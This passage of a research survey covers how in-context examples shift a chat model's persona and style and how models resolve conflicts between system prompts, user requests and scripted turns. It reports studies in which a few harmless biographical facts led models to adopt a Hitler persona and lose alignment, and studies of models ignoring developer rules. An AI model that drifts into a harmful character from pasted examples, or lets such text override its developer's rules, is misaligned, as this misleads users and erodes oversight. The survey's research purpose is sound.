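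The team measured the probability of a single word, whereas a reply in slang involves hundreds of choices of word and construction. Each kind of choice may have its own starting tendency, so vocabulary could switch to slang after far fewer examples than grammar does. The invented numbers above don't show how many pairs a user needs, because the answer depends on b, and the experiment provides no value of b for slang. Three examples give a probability of 0.09 with b = −4 and 0.43 with b = −2.

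### When the examples disagree

In the persona tests, all the examples pointed the same way. Chats are usually messier. In the running case, the context already holds several formal replies when the user pastes in the slangy pairs, and those replies are examples too. The derivation extends naturally to mixtures. If k of the N examples fit the persona and d fit the default, then

log odds = b + γN^(−α) × (k − d)

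With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, sixteen slangy examples alone give a probability of 0.50. Adding four formal ones lowers it to 0.21, and the user would then need about 26 slangy examples in total to reach the crossover. This version of the formula predicts that equal numbers of opposing examples cancel out and that their order doesn't matter, and both predictions can be tested.

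Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, had already tested the effect of order on classification tasks, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative. Some examples used the normal labels and others swapped them. The normal labels came first in one version, the swapped labels came first in another, and a third alternated between them. If order had no effect, all three versions should have produced the same predictions once a model had seen equal numbers of both. In almost every combination of model and task, the predictions differed, and the models leaned towards whichever labelling they had seen last.

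This result refutes the simple count, but favouring recent examples isn't necessarily irrational. When a label's meaning can change halfway through, recent examples are better evidence of its present meaning. In a chat, too, a user's last three messages are usually a better guide to what they want than the first three. A Bayesian model that allowed for such changes would also favour recent examples. The formula above doesn't, because it treats the persona as fixed for the whole conversation.

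Kossen and colleagues also found a limit to how much examples can help. With consistently swapped labels, the models did better than guessing but remained less certain than with normal labels, and further examples eventually stopped helping. Under the formula, by contrast, enough examples always bring the probability close to 1. The models were from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, and none had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings that shaped later chat models. In Bigelow and colleagues' test with swapped labels, a newer model did adopt the swap after enough examples, so the limit may apply only to older models or particular tasks.

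Opposing examples don't always cancel out, either. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, filled the context with equal numbers of two kinds of answer. One kind gave harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler in the first person. In the other, an AI explained, for instance, that it had no birthplace. They put tags around only the biographical answers. The model took on the Hitler persona almost every time the next question also had tags, but stayed closer to its usual self when the question had none. Moving the tags to the AI answers reversed the result.

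The model had evidently linked each persona to a format instead of averaging the two personas. Something similar could happen in an ordinary chat without tags. If a user's slangy example pairs are all about football and the formal replies are all about tax, the next question about tax may still get a formal answer.

### Is the updating Bayesian?

A formula derived using Bayes' rule can fit behaviour that doesn't follow Bayes' rule in other respects. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and has to predict a later one. If it first makes up 25 more flips and reads them, its forecast may change in a single run, but its average forecast over many runs should stay the same, because the made-up flips contain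 no information.

Most of the models passed this test with 25 made-up coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent with 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in a task with written descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They used artificial data and models that are now old, but this kind of failure matters for chats because a chat model that treats its own earlier replies as fresh evidence about who is speaking can move further from the default than the user's examples justify.

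More capable models seem to come closer to Bayes' rule. Atkinson (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated their credences more consistently with the theorem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a series of observations and compared the probabilities they stated with the correct ones. In one task, the models had to identify invented proteins from experimental results. All five models diverged substantially from the correct probabilities after a few observations when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the newer models computed the probabilities in simple cases almost exactly, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

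These results don't transfer directly to personas. Filbry and colleagues asked models to state their probabilities, while Bigelow and colleagues read them from the models' next-word predictions, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Reasoning before replying could lead a model to adopt slang because the user seems to want it, or to keep its role because somebody seems to be trying to change it.

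Filbry and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models were Bayesian only on average over different orderings of the context. Bigelow and colleagues similarly report that their formula fits averages better than individual sequences. The formula should therefore predict a model's average behavior across a thousand users who each paste in sixteen examples more reliably than its behavior with one user who gives three particular pairs in a particular order.

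### Pattern copying

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the model copies patterns from its context without inferring anything about a speaker. An attention head is a component that controls how much each earlier token influences the current prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a kind that copies patterns, called an induction head. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, after "A B", a second "A" makes "B" more likely.

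Every assistant turn in a chat opens with the same marker, so induction heads have a repeated pattern to match. If a developer writes three assistant turns that begin with "nah", an induction head should raise the probability of "nah" after the next marker, which would change how the model sounds without changing its character.

Researchers can test the importance of these heads by switching them off. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that disabling 1% of them substantially reduced what models learned from examples. Blocking only the heads' copying pattern did about as much damage. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports mixed results in Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Bigelow and colleagues' study. Disabling one induction head made little difference on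 inputs that contained a pattern. Disabling three improved performance on some inputs without a pattern, but disabling more than three easily broke the model. Researchers can learn little about what the disabled heads did from a model that no longer works at all, so this kind of experiment has limited power.

Literal copying can't explain the persona results, because half the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", but a looser form of copying might. Given a statement about manipulating colleagues, the model could attend to an earlier statement about manipulating friends and reuse the answer given there. The 2022 paper argues that induction heads contribute to more than word-for-word repetition. But the looser the copying, the harder it is to distinguish from inference about what sort of person would give these answers.

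The two accounts may also describe the same process at different levels. Bayes' rule specifies how much a set of examples should change the prediction, and attention heads could help produce roughly that change. Bigelow and colleagues leave open which algorithm does the updating. In the running example, copying seems the simpler explanation for the slang itself, since the words are already in the context. Copying is a much weaker explanation when examples on one subject change answers on another.

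### From harmless facts to a different character

The biographical examples in Berczi and colleagues' study covered details such as birthplace, daily habits and favourite music, and none was political or cruel. The team asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 who they were, then asked them unrelated questions. A judge model scored the answers to the unrelated questions for alignment, meaning how closely they matched a well-behaved assistant's values.

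As the number of facts grew, the rate at which Llama claimed the new identity rose along an S-shaped curve, with a crossover near six facts. Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted this curve well. As the models claimed the new identity more often, their alignment scores on the unrelated questions fell. GPT-4.1 claimed the identity at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80 out of 100. How far Llama's score fell depended heavily on the questions. In the main experiment, its score on five questions fell to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. In a later comparison, it scored 53 on those questions and 74 on a broader set of 38, many of which had little to do with the persona.

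Berczi and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian version of Occam's razor. The model could treat each odd answer as a separate exception to the Assistant's usual behaviour, or it could explain all of them with one character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of the character over the Assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and that the character would give each answer with probability 0.5 and the Assistant with probability 0.1. Each answer then multiplies the character's odds by five. After four answers the Assistant is still more likely, but after five the character is about three times as likely as the Assistant. Adopting the character means adopting its opinions as well as its birthplace, which would explain why the change spreads to other subjects.

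The explanation implies that examples should have broad effects only if they point to a character the model already knows, and the failures fit this. Up to 90 examples in the context about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names produced essentially no change of persona. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) on such bird names did change a model's persona, so it can have effects that the same material in the context doesn't. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular relationship between how strongly a fine-tuned persona appears in the domain of training and how strongly it appears elsewhere, across model families.

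In-context effects look less regular so far. Facts about American presidents led to president-like responses 40 to 60% of the time with 32 examples. Another test used examples from the *Terminator* films, in which the same machine is a killer in one period and a protector in another. GPT-4.1, which had been the model more resistant to the Hitler persona, gave the killer's answers 44% of the time after one example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. A starting tendency evidently depends on both the model and the persona, so a model that resists one persona may quickly adopt another.

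Examples can also push in the opposite direction. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then supplied examples of ordinary AI answers. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but 14% after five passes. The extra training had shifted the model's starting tendency too far for the examples to fully offset. In early versions of the fine-tuned model, the first four to eight AI answers even made the Hitler persona more common. The researchers suspect this happened because the question-and-answer layout resembled the training data. If so, the layout was acting as evidence for the persona before the content of the answers had much effect.

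A reader who tried to reproduce the result pasted fifteen of the facts into a single user message. Llama 3.3 70B commented on the profile instead of adopting it, writing that the answers seemed to describe someone with traditional views from an earlier era. One of the researchers replied that they had seen the same thing, and that taking on a persona from examples is "largely role-play". The model infers which character the user seems to want and plays it.

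In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such examples change what a model internally represents as true. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. Then they gave models up to 32 biographical answers from a historical figure such as Darwin. The models increasingly spoke as that figure, but their internal representation of what was true changed little. Still, false statements that the figure would have believed scored somewhat higher on the probe than comparable falsehoods he would have rejected. On Llama 3.3 70B this gap was 0.46, about half the gap produced by a system prompt describing the character. Neutral facts and facts shuffled together from different people didn't produce the same effect, so the examples had to fit one person.

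The probe measures factual truth, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's values remain equally stable while it plays a role. The distinction may not matter much to the person who receives the reply, since a harmful answer is still harmful when the model is playing a role. The reader's failed replication is more relevant to the running case, because the user there also pastes the examples into a single message. With nothing else to go on, the model could take three slangy pairs as text to discuss and answer in its usual register.

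## When examples show one thing and the written rule says another

Suppose a developer's system prompt says "Answer formally", but the three sample assistant turns after it are curt and slangy. The formula in the previous section can treat the rule as a shift in the starting tendency, b, but it doesn't give the size of that shift, so only experiments can show whether the examples outweigh the rule.

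### What a rule leaves open

A rule usually names one property. "Answer formally" doesn't specify length, layout or how much to explain, but an example shows all three. Suppose a sample answers a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened with "1889, easy one". The wording is informal, but the answer is also short and gives no background. A model could follow the rule and still learn from the example by writing "It opened in 1889.", which is formal but still short and without background. On any property the rule doesn't mention, the example has to override only the model's default.

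*LittleLearner* (2026), a study of small models with a controlled, school-level range of knowledge, shows how readily a model matches the length of its examples. The researchers gave a chat-tuned model with 5 billion parameters the same sample maths questions with solutions in different formats, including bare equations averaging 99 characters and prose averaging 374. The model adjusted the length of its answers to match the samples. Only the prose samples made it more accurate than it was without samples, and every other format made it less accurate.

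Models also copy wording that stays constant across examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the worked solutions to maths problems all contained "Let's think step by step", which made the model more likely to write that phrase itself. Nearly all of the increase disappeared when the researchers hid some of the text the examples shared. A developer who writes three samples in a hurry may therefore accidentally teach the model a habit, such as opening every answer with the same word.

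### Early experiments

The first influential study of what models take from examples used examples that conflicted with the facts rather than with a written rule. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

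Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated text usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. When the models were used in the standard way, replacing the answer labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16. The examples seem to have shown the models what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible, more than which answer was right. By analogy, a sample answer written in slang should still teach slang even if its facts are wrong. But Kossen and colleagues later found that consistently swapped labels do change predictions, so the models did not ignore the content of examples altogether. Random labels are a weaker test because they don't point to any alternative rule.

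In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested T5, an older language model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, on tasks it had not seen. In one condition, they kept two correct examples of a task but replaced its written definition with that of a randomly chosen task, so the definition conflicted with the examples. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers in six categories of English tasks.

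| Task | Correct definition alone | Wrong definition, two examples | Correct definition, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability of questions | 49.8 | 53.3 | 63.6 |
| Cause and effect | 50.0 | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| Coreference (what a pronoun refers to) | 36.1 | 41.1 | 48.1 |
| Purpose of a line of dialogue | 43.2 | 33.8 | 57.0 |
| Word analogies | 19.7 | 38.2 | 51.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 40.1 | 28.3 | 46.6 |

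In these six categories, a random instruction with good examples beats the correct instruction alone only three times, and the averages are almost equal, at 40.1 and 39.8. Gu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it "mostly outperforms" the correct instruction. The correct definition with examples averages about 53, so the definition still mattered a good deal when examples were present. *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, a survey by Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), therefore overstates the finding when it says that models even abandoned detailed definitions once they had examples. Examples did make the model less sensitive to the order of the definition's words. Shuffling them cut the answerability score from 49.8 to 20.1 without examples, but only from 63.6 to 59.4 with examples.

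In *Intuitive or Dependent?*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. They added three examples to the prompts for ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna-13B. Some sets of examples showed the correct answer despite a misleading passage, some followed the passage into error, and some mixed the two. The first kind didn't always improve on having no examples, even though it demonstrated how to resist misleading passages. Ying and colleagues suggest that examples may determine the pattern of the output more than how the model reasons about a conflict, or that the longer prompt may have interfered. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

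### Newer models

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) contains the closest test to the formal prompt. A user tells the model to behave in a certain way, such as answering in a particular language, always outputting a specific token or adopting a persona. Scripted assistant turns then show a competing pattern, and the researchers measure how often the next reply follows the instruction. They tested 13 models with 16 instructions and up to 50 turns. Average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across models and were largely uncorrelated with standard measures of capability.

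Current models vary too widely to say in general whether a model will follow the examples or the written rule. Some imitate the examples almost every time, and others almost never do. A developer can't tell from a model's benchmark scores which it will do. Differences in post-training may be the cause, but that is a guess.

Even a very short contradiction can be effective. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as meaning another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. In their example, "letter" means "mouse", and the model must complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the rule raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and cut that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

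The researchers then inserted a single sentence between the rule and the test, without linking it to either. The effect depended on how the sentence used the words:

- "The letter eats crumbs" agrees with the rule and changed almost nothing.
- "The mouse eats crumbs" uses "mouse" in its ordinary sense, and the model went back to preferring "mouse".
- A sentence with "mouse" where "letter" would normally go implies the opposite rule, and it also reversed the model's preference.

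The same sentences had little effect without a rule before them. A contrary sentence reversed the rule even when the rule was meant to hold "for the rest of this conversation". Goworek and Dubossarsky compare this with how people understand requests. After "Put the kettle on", the question "Do we have some orange juice left?" changes what the listener thinks the speaker wants, although it doesn't withdraw the request. So it can be sensible to treat a rule as open to revision, but one ordinary sentence is a weak reason to drop an explicit rule.

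The result comes from one mid-sized model, which answered without reasoning first. Also, only the prompt supports a made-up word meaning, whereas the model's training supports a rule to be formal. A single casual sentence should therefore weaken "Answer formally" less than a single contradictory sentence weakened "letter means mouse".

### Earlier replies as examples

If a model's earlier replies act as examples, a reply that breaks a rule should make the model more likely to break it again. This effect is hard to measure in ordinary chats. A model that breaks the rule twice may have copied its first mistake, but both questions may also have been difficult, or the rule may have been too far back in a long conversation.

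Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separated these causes by scripting the conversation history. They began each conversation with one of 28 rules that a program can check, such as responding in three sentences, and filled the following turns with prewritten exchanges. They edited every earlier reply to follow the rule, edited every one to break it, or left the replies unchanged. The model then answered a new question at the end of a conversation of 10, 25 or 50 turns.

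All four models complied most often after a history of compliance and much less often after a history of violations. This difference mattered more as conversations grew longer. Length can't explain it, because the 50-turn question-and-answer conversations averaged 4,745 tokens when the replies followed the rule and 4,865 when they broke it. Gemma 2 27B complied more often after unedited everyday dialogue than after question-and-answer exchanges that followed the rule every time, probably because the dialogues were shorter.

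This is good evidence that earlier replies act as examples, and that they can support a rule as well as undermine it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single lapse, since the histories contained up to 49 violations in a row. The user also never objects, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the user no longer cares about the rule. The models, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, are old by now.

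*IHEval* (2025), a benchmark for following system messages, covers a milder case. Models had to follow formatting rules in the system message when their previous reply or the user's previous instruction conflicted with those rules. Scores fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the previous exchange conflicted. Even a little conflicting history can therefore weaken a rule, although some of the drop comes from the user's conflicting instruction and not from the model imitating its earlier reply.

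A model that seems to follow a rule reliably when tested with one question can still break it repeatedly in a long conversation. In a hypothetical case, a model breaks a rule in 2% of its replies, independently each time. The chance of at least one lapse in 50 replies is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the first lapse raises the rate to 10%, the average wait for the next one falls from 50 replies to 10.

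### Forbidding a style by name

A prohibition such as "Don't use slang" may not cancel the casual examples, because it has to mention what it forbids, and language models tend to give a higher probability to words that are already in the context. This effect is called contextual entrainment. Goworek and Dubossarsky saw signs of it in their experiment, where rules that named certain words made those words somewhat more likely even in sentences where the rule gave no reason to use them.

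A rule against a style can backfire if it lists the banned expressions, because the list puts them into the context. "Don't use slang" mentions only the word "slang", which isn't slangy, so repeating it would do little harm. Suppose a model by default writes "gonna" in one reply out of 10,000. Banning "gonna" by name can hardly lower that rate, but mentioning the word could raise it. If casual examples have already pushed the rate to one in two, the ban has far more room to lower it and is much more likely to be worth the risk of mentioning the word.

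There is little direct evidence on whether mentioning a banned word or style does harm in itself. According to Lou and colleagues' survey, models often fail to follow negated instructions, and some negations even lower performance, but the studies it cites date from 2022. Robinette and colleagues tested bans, such as a rule never to use the word "green" followed by a question about the colour of grass on a sunny day, but their main results pool these bans with rules about sentence counts and bullet points. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the mention by comparing "avoid slang" with "write formally" and with an unrelated sentence that contains the same words as the ban.

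### What strengthens the rule

Written instructions can have a strong effect when they specify how to treat the rest of the context. Ying and colleagues told models in one prompt to rely on the supplied passage and in another to rely on their own memory. They scored each model from −1, for always following the passage, to 1, for always following memory. GPT-4's score differed by 0.8 between the two prompts, and LLaMA-2-13B-chat's by 0.31. "Use the samples only as a guide to content, and answer formally" may therefore work better than "Answer formally", which doesn't mention the samples, though the study tested facts and not style.

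A rule is also easier for a model to follow when it agrees with what the model learned in training. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) asked Qwen models of several sizes to do familiar tasks with a clearly defined change to the usual aim. The small models often performed the task as usual. Larger ones generally did better, but not on every task. In the formal prompt, the rule and the model's default both favour formality, so the casual examples have to outweigh both. A developer who asks for slang but supplies formal examples has a harder problem, because the examples and the default both work against the rule.

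Position probably matters too. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, the contrary sentence always came after the rule, so the model may have favoured it partly because it was more recent. Putting the rule after the samples, or repeating it there, would give it the same advantage.

The simplest remedy is to rewrite the examples so that they follow the rule. Lou and colleagues advise prompt writers that examples are useful in most cases and that the choice of examples matters a lot. But even examples that follow the rule don't always help. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with a rule to reply with only the option's label, then added three examples that obeyed the rule. On a standard test of general knowledge, average accuracy rose by 3.1 points when the labels were letters and fell by 0.2 when they were numbers,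 and neither change was statistically significant. The effect varied widely between models and even within one. With the examples added, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 27 points when the labels were letters and lost 14 when they were numbers.

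## Requests to drop an earlier rule, and whose instruction prevails

In the running case, the user writes "forget the formal rule" and the next reply is informal. If the user set the rule, the model was right to comply. If the developer set it in the system prompt, the model should normally have stayed formal. If nobody set a rule, the user is only asking the model to depart from its default. The user may not know which case applies, because people who chat with a model usually can't see the system prompt.

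### Levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sorts instructions into five levels of authority.

| Level | Source of the instruction | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in a system message | Root instructions |
| Developer | The developer's messages, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher levels; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
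| User | The user's messages, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher levels; users and developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Any of the above, including an implied wish of the user or developer |

OpenAI reserves the term "system message" for its own messages, so an outside developer's system prompt counts as a developer message.

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. When they have the same authority, a later message replaces an earlier one if it contradicts or overrides it, or changes the context so that the earlier one is no longer relevant. If the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should assume the earlier context still matters, as long as that is plausible. A joke halfway through a formal exchange therefore shouldn't cancel a request for formality, but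 the message "forget the formal rule" should.

Text such as the model's own earlier replies, tool output and anything the user quotes has no authority. Sample assistant turns therefore shouldn't outweigh a developer's written rule, although many models follow them anyway. The slangy pairs in the running case are probably quoted text rather than instructions. They can still show the model what the user would like, which is enough to change some defaults.

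The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is usually up to three months ahead of the models, which don't yet fully match it. OpenAI has also released tests that Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) as a measure of how well models follow the document. The company reports broad improvement from older to newer models, but concedes that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules.

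### Departing from a default that nobody stated

OpenAI's Model Spec places tone and style at the guideline level, so a user can change them implicitly. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, although the Model Spec discourages abuse by default.

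Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI says they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Three slangy examples can therefore justify a slangy answer, but neither the examples nor a friendly conversation justifies agreeing with a user's false claim.

Examples can shift the professional register whether or not a developer wants them to, but the register also gives way because developers want it to be adjustable. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, to give users more control and avoid being paternalistic. A default tone is the company's best guess about what people want when they haven't said, so the model has little reason to keep it once they have.

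OpenAI also keeps changing the default register. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. Users could also choose a different base style and adjust the warmth and number of emoji in settings. In February, OpenAI made the same model's replies more measured. In March, it reduced caveats and teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant use fewer bullet points. A study of the default register therefore describes a particular release, and in the January update OpenAI deliberately made that register easier to change. The levels of authority seem more stable, since OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 revision of the Model Spec mentions no change to them.

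### Contradicting the developer

Suppose a bank's system prompt tells the model to answer formally, and a customer writes "drop the formality". Under the Model Spec, the model should stay formal. OpenAI lets developers set such restrictions because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. A bank that doesn't mind informality can write "be formal unless the customer prefers otherwise", so the two instructions don't conflict.

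Models often fail to follow this ranking. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models of the 2024 generation on 100 tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. They added six pairs of requirements that no reply can satisfy together:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lower case
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
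- two given keywords included or avoided
- the word "like" at least five times or less than twice.

One requirement went into the system message and the other into the user's message, along with the task. Each pair was also tested with the two requirements swapped, which gives 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 test cases. A program checked which requirement each reply met.

When given only one requirement, the models met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. The table shows results for short prompts, except the last column, which averages over short and long prompts and three ways of writing the system message.

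| Model | One requirement | System's requirement, under conflict | Same, with "You must always follow this constraint" | Average under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
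| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

Even with an emphatic system message, GPT-4o followed the developer in fewer than two thirds of cases.

A reply can fail to follow the developer because it follows the user or because it satisfies neither of them. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues use the priority adherence ratio:

PAR = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

R₁ is the share of replies that satisfy only the requirement with priority, and R₂ is the share that satisfy only the other one. A second measure, constraint bias, shows which requirement a model prefers when neither has priority:

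CB = (R_c1 − R_c2) / (R_c1 + R_c2)

Here R_c1 and R_c2 are the shares of replies that satisfy each requirement when both are in the user's message, averaged over both orders. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means the model always chooses the same requirement.

In an invented example, the developer asks for French and the user for English in 100 chats. The model answers in French 30 times, in English 60 times and in a mixture 10 times. In another 100 chats, the developer asks for English and the user for French, and the model answers in English 80 times, in French 10 times and in a mixture 10 times. It follows the developer 110 times and the user 70, so PAR = 110/180, or about 0.61. When both requests are in the user's message, the model answers in English 70% of the time and in French 20%, so its bias towards English is (70 − 20)/(70 + 20), or about 0.56.

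Much of this model's moderate compliance with the developer (a PAR of 0.61) comes from a tendency to reply in English. Excluding mixed replies, it follows the developer in 80 of 90 replies when the developer wants English, but in only 30 of 90 when the developer wants French.

The real models had strong biases too. All six tended towards lower case, more sentences and leaving the keywords out. They differed on length, with Qwen tending towards short texts and Llama 8B towards long ones. A developer's rule is likely to hold better when it matches what the model tends to do anyway. "Be formal" might therefore have done better than these requirements, though Geng and colleagues did not test tone.

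PAR can also overstate how well a model follows the developer, because it leaves out replies that satisfy neither side. When GPT-4o explicitly mentioned the conflict, it followed the developer in 47.9% of replies, the user in 0.7% and neither in 51.4%. Its PAR for those replies was still almost 0.99. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o so rarely sided with the user because OpenAI trained it on instruction hierarchies. If they are right, the training was better at stopping the model from following the user than at getting it to produce an acceptable reply.

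### Bosses, experts and majorities

Geng and colleagues also tested whether three models respond to kinds of authority common in ordinary writing. They put both requirements into one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a large majority and a minority. The table gives the PAR for the requirement attributed to the source with higher standing.

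| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

They conclude that models learn social hierarchies from pre-training text, and that these hierarchies influence behaviour more than the system and user roles added in post-training.

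A model that ignored the labels should score about 50%, because each requirement came from the side with the higher standing in half of the cases. Only the majority label produced scores clearly above that in all three models. Qwen barely favoured the CEO, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO. Scores for following the system over the user are low partly because the system's requirement is separate from the task, while the user's is right beside it. Putting both requirements in one message removes that disadvantage, so scores would rise even if the social labels had no effect.

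### When the system prompt makes a rule weaker

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, included a control for this problem. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting requirements, which covered tone as well as language, formatting and wording. In the control, both requirements were in the user's message. Their measure, the system authority delta, compares the two arrangements:

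SAD = share of replies that follow the system's requirement − share that follow the same requirement when it comes first in the user's message

For example, if a model follows the first of two user requests 40% of the time, but only 20% of the time when that request moves to the system prompt, which has more authority, its SAD is −0.20.

This happened in three of the eight models. Llama-3.1-8B had a SAD of −0.29, another Llama model −0.26 and Qwen2.5-7B −0.15. Three models gave the system prompt extra weight: Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19). The other two were close to zero. One of these, Gemma-3-27B, has a chat template with no system role. The template adds the developer's text to the user's turn, so the model may be unable to tell the two apart.

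Each model met single requirements at least 94% of the time, so the models were able to follow them. When instructions conflicted, the models followed the system instruction in 10 to 96% of replies. Among the more recent Gemma models, larger ones did better. This suggests that neither the developer's weak position in 2024 nor the newest models' better results should be taken as typical of chat models in general, so developers have to test the model they intend to use.

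The wording of the system prompt improved compliance in only some models. A system prompt that claimed authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points over a plain one but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's. Models also respond to cues unrelated to authority. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-priority instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, by 3 points on average. The change of language probably makes the boundary between the instructions easier to detect.

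### What happens inside the model

Llama-3.1-8B rarely follows the system message, but its activations do reflect the conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on its activations at the last token before the reply. The best probe predicted which side would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve because some conflicts nearly always go the same way. However, a classifier given only which requirements were in conflict, how the messages were worded and which side had which requirement reached 0.80, so the activations contained a good deal of further information. The researchers found similar signals in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

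The probe detects which side's instruction Llama will follow, which may not be the side Llama represents as having authority. A model about to write French must represent something about French before it starts. The result shows that Llama's choice is settled, or nearly so, before its first word, but it doesn't show that Llama represents the developer as having authority and then fails to act on that.

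The researchers then tried steering the model to change the outcome. They took four pairs of requirements, including JSON against plain text and bulleted against numbered lists, and trained a probe for each. Adding the average of the four probe directions to the activations at layer 12 raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system instruction from 13.2 to 53.0%. Each direction alone worked less well. At a somewhat lower strength, the share was between 11 and 26% with a single direction and 39.5% with the average.

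The direction that best separated the two outcomes was almost useless for steering. It reached only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. A direction can therefore be a reliable sign of the outcome without being a good way to control it. Even the average direction left two of the eight arrangements of requirements near zero, and the steering experiment covered only one small model. The experiment offers a promising lead on how models settle such conflicts, but it is far from a method that a bank could use to keep its chatbot formal.

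### More than two ranks

An agent may receive instructions from a company, a team, a user, a file and a tool, each with different authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ManyIH-Bench, a benchmark for such cases that has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. Each ranked instruction carries a number, and the prompt explains that lower numbers take priority. If two instructions with the same number conflict, the later one takes priority.

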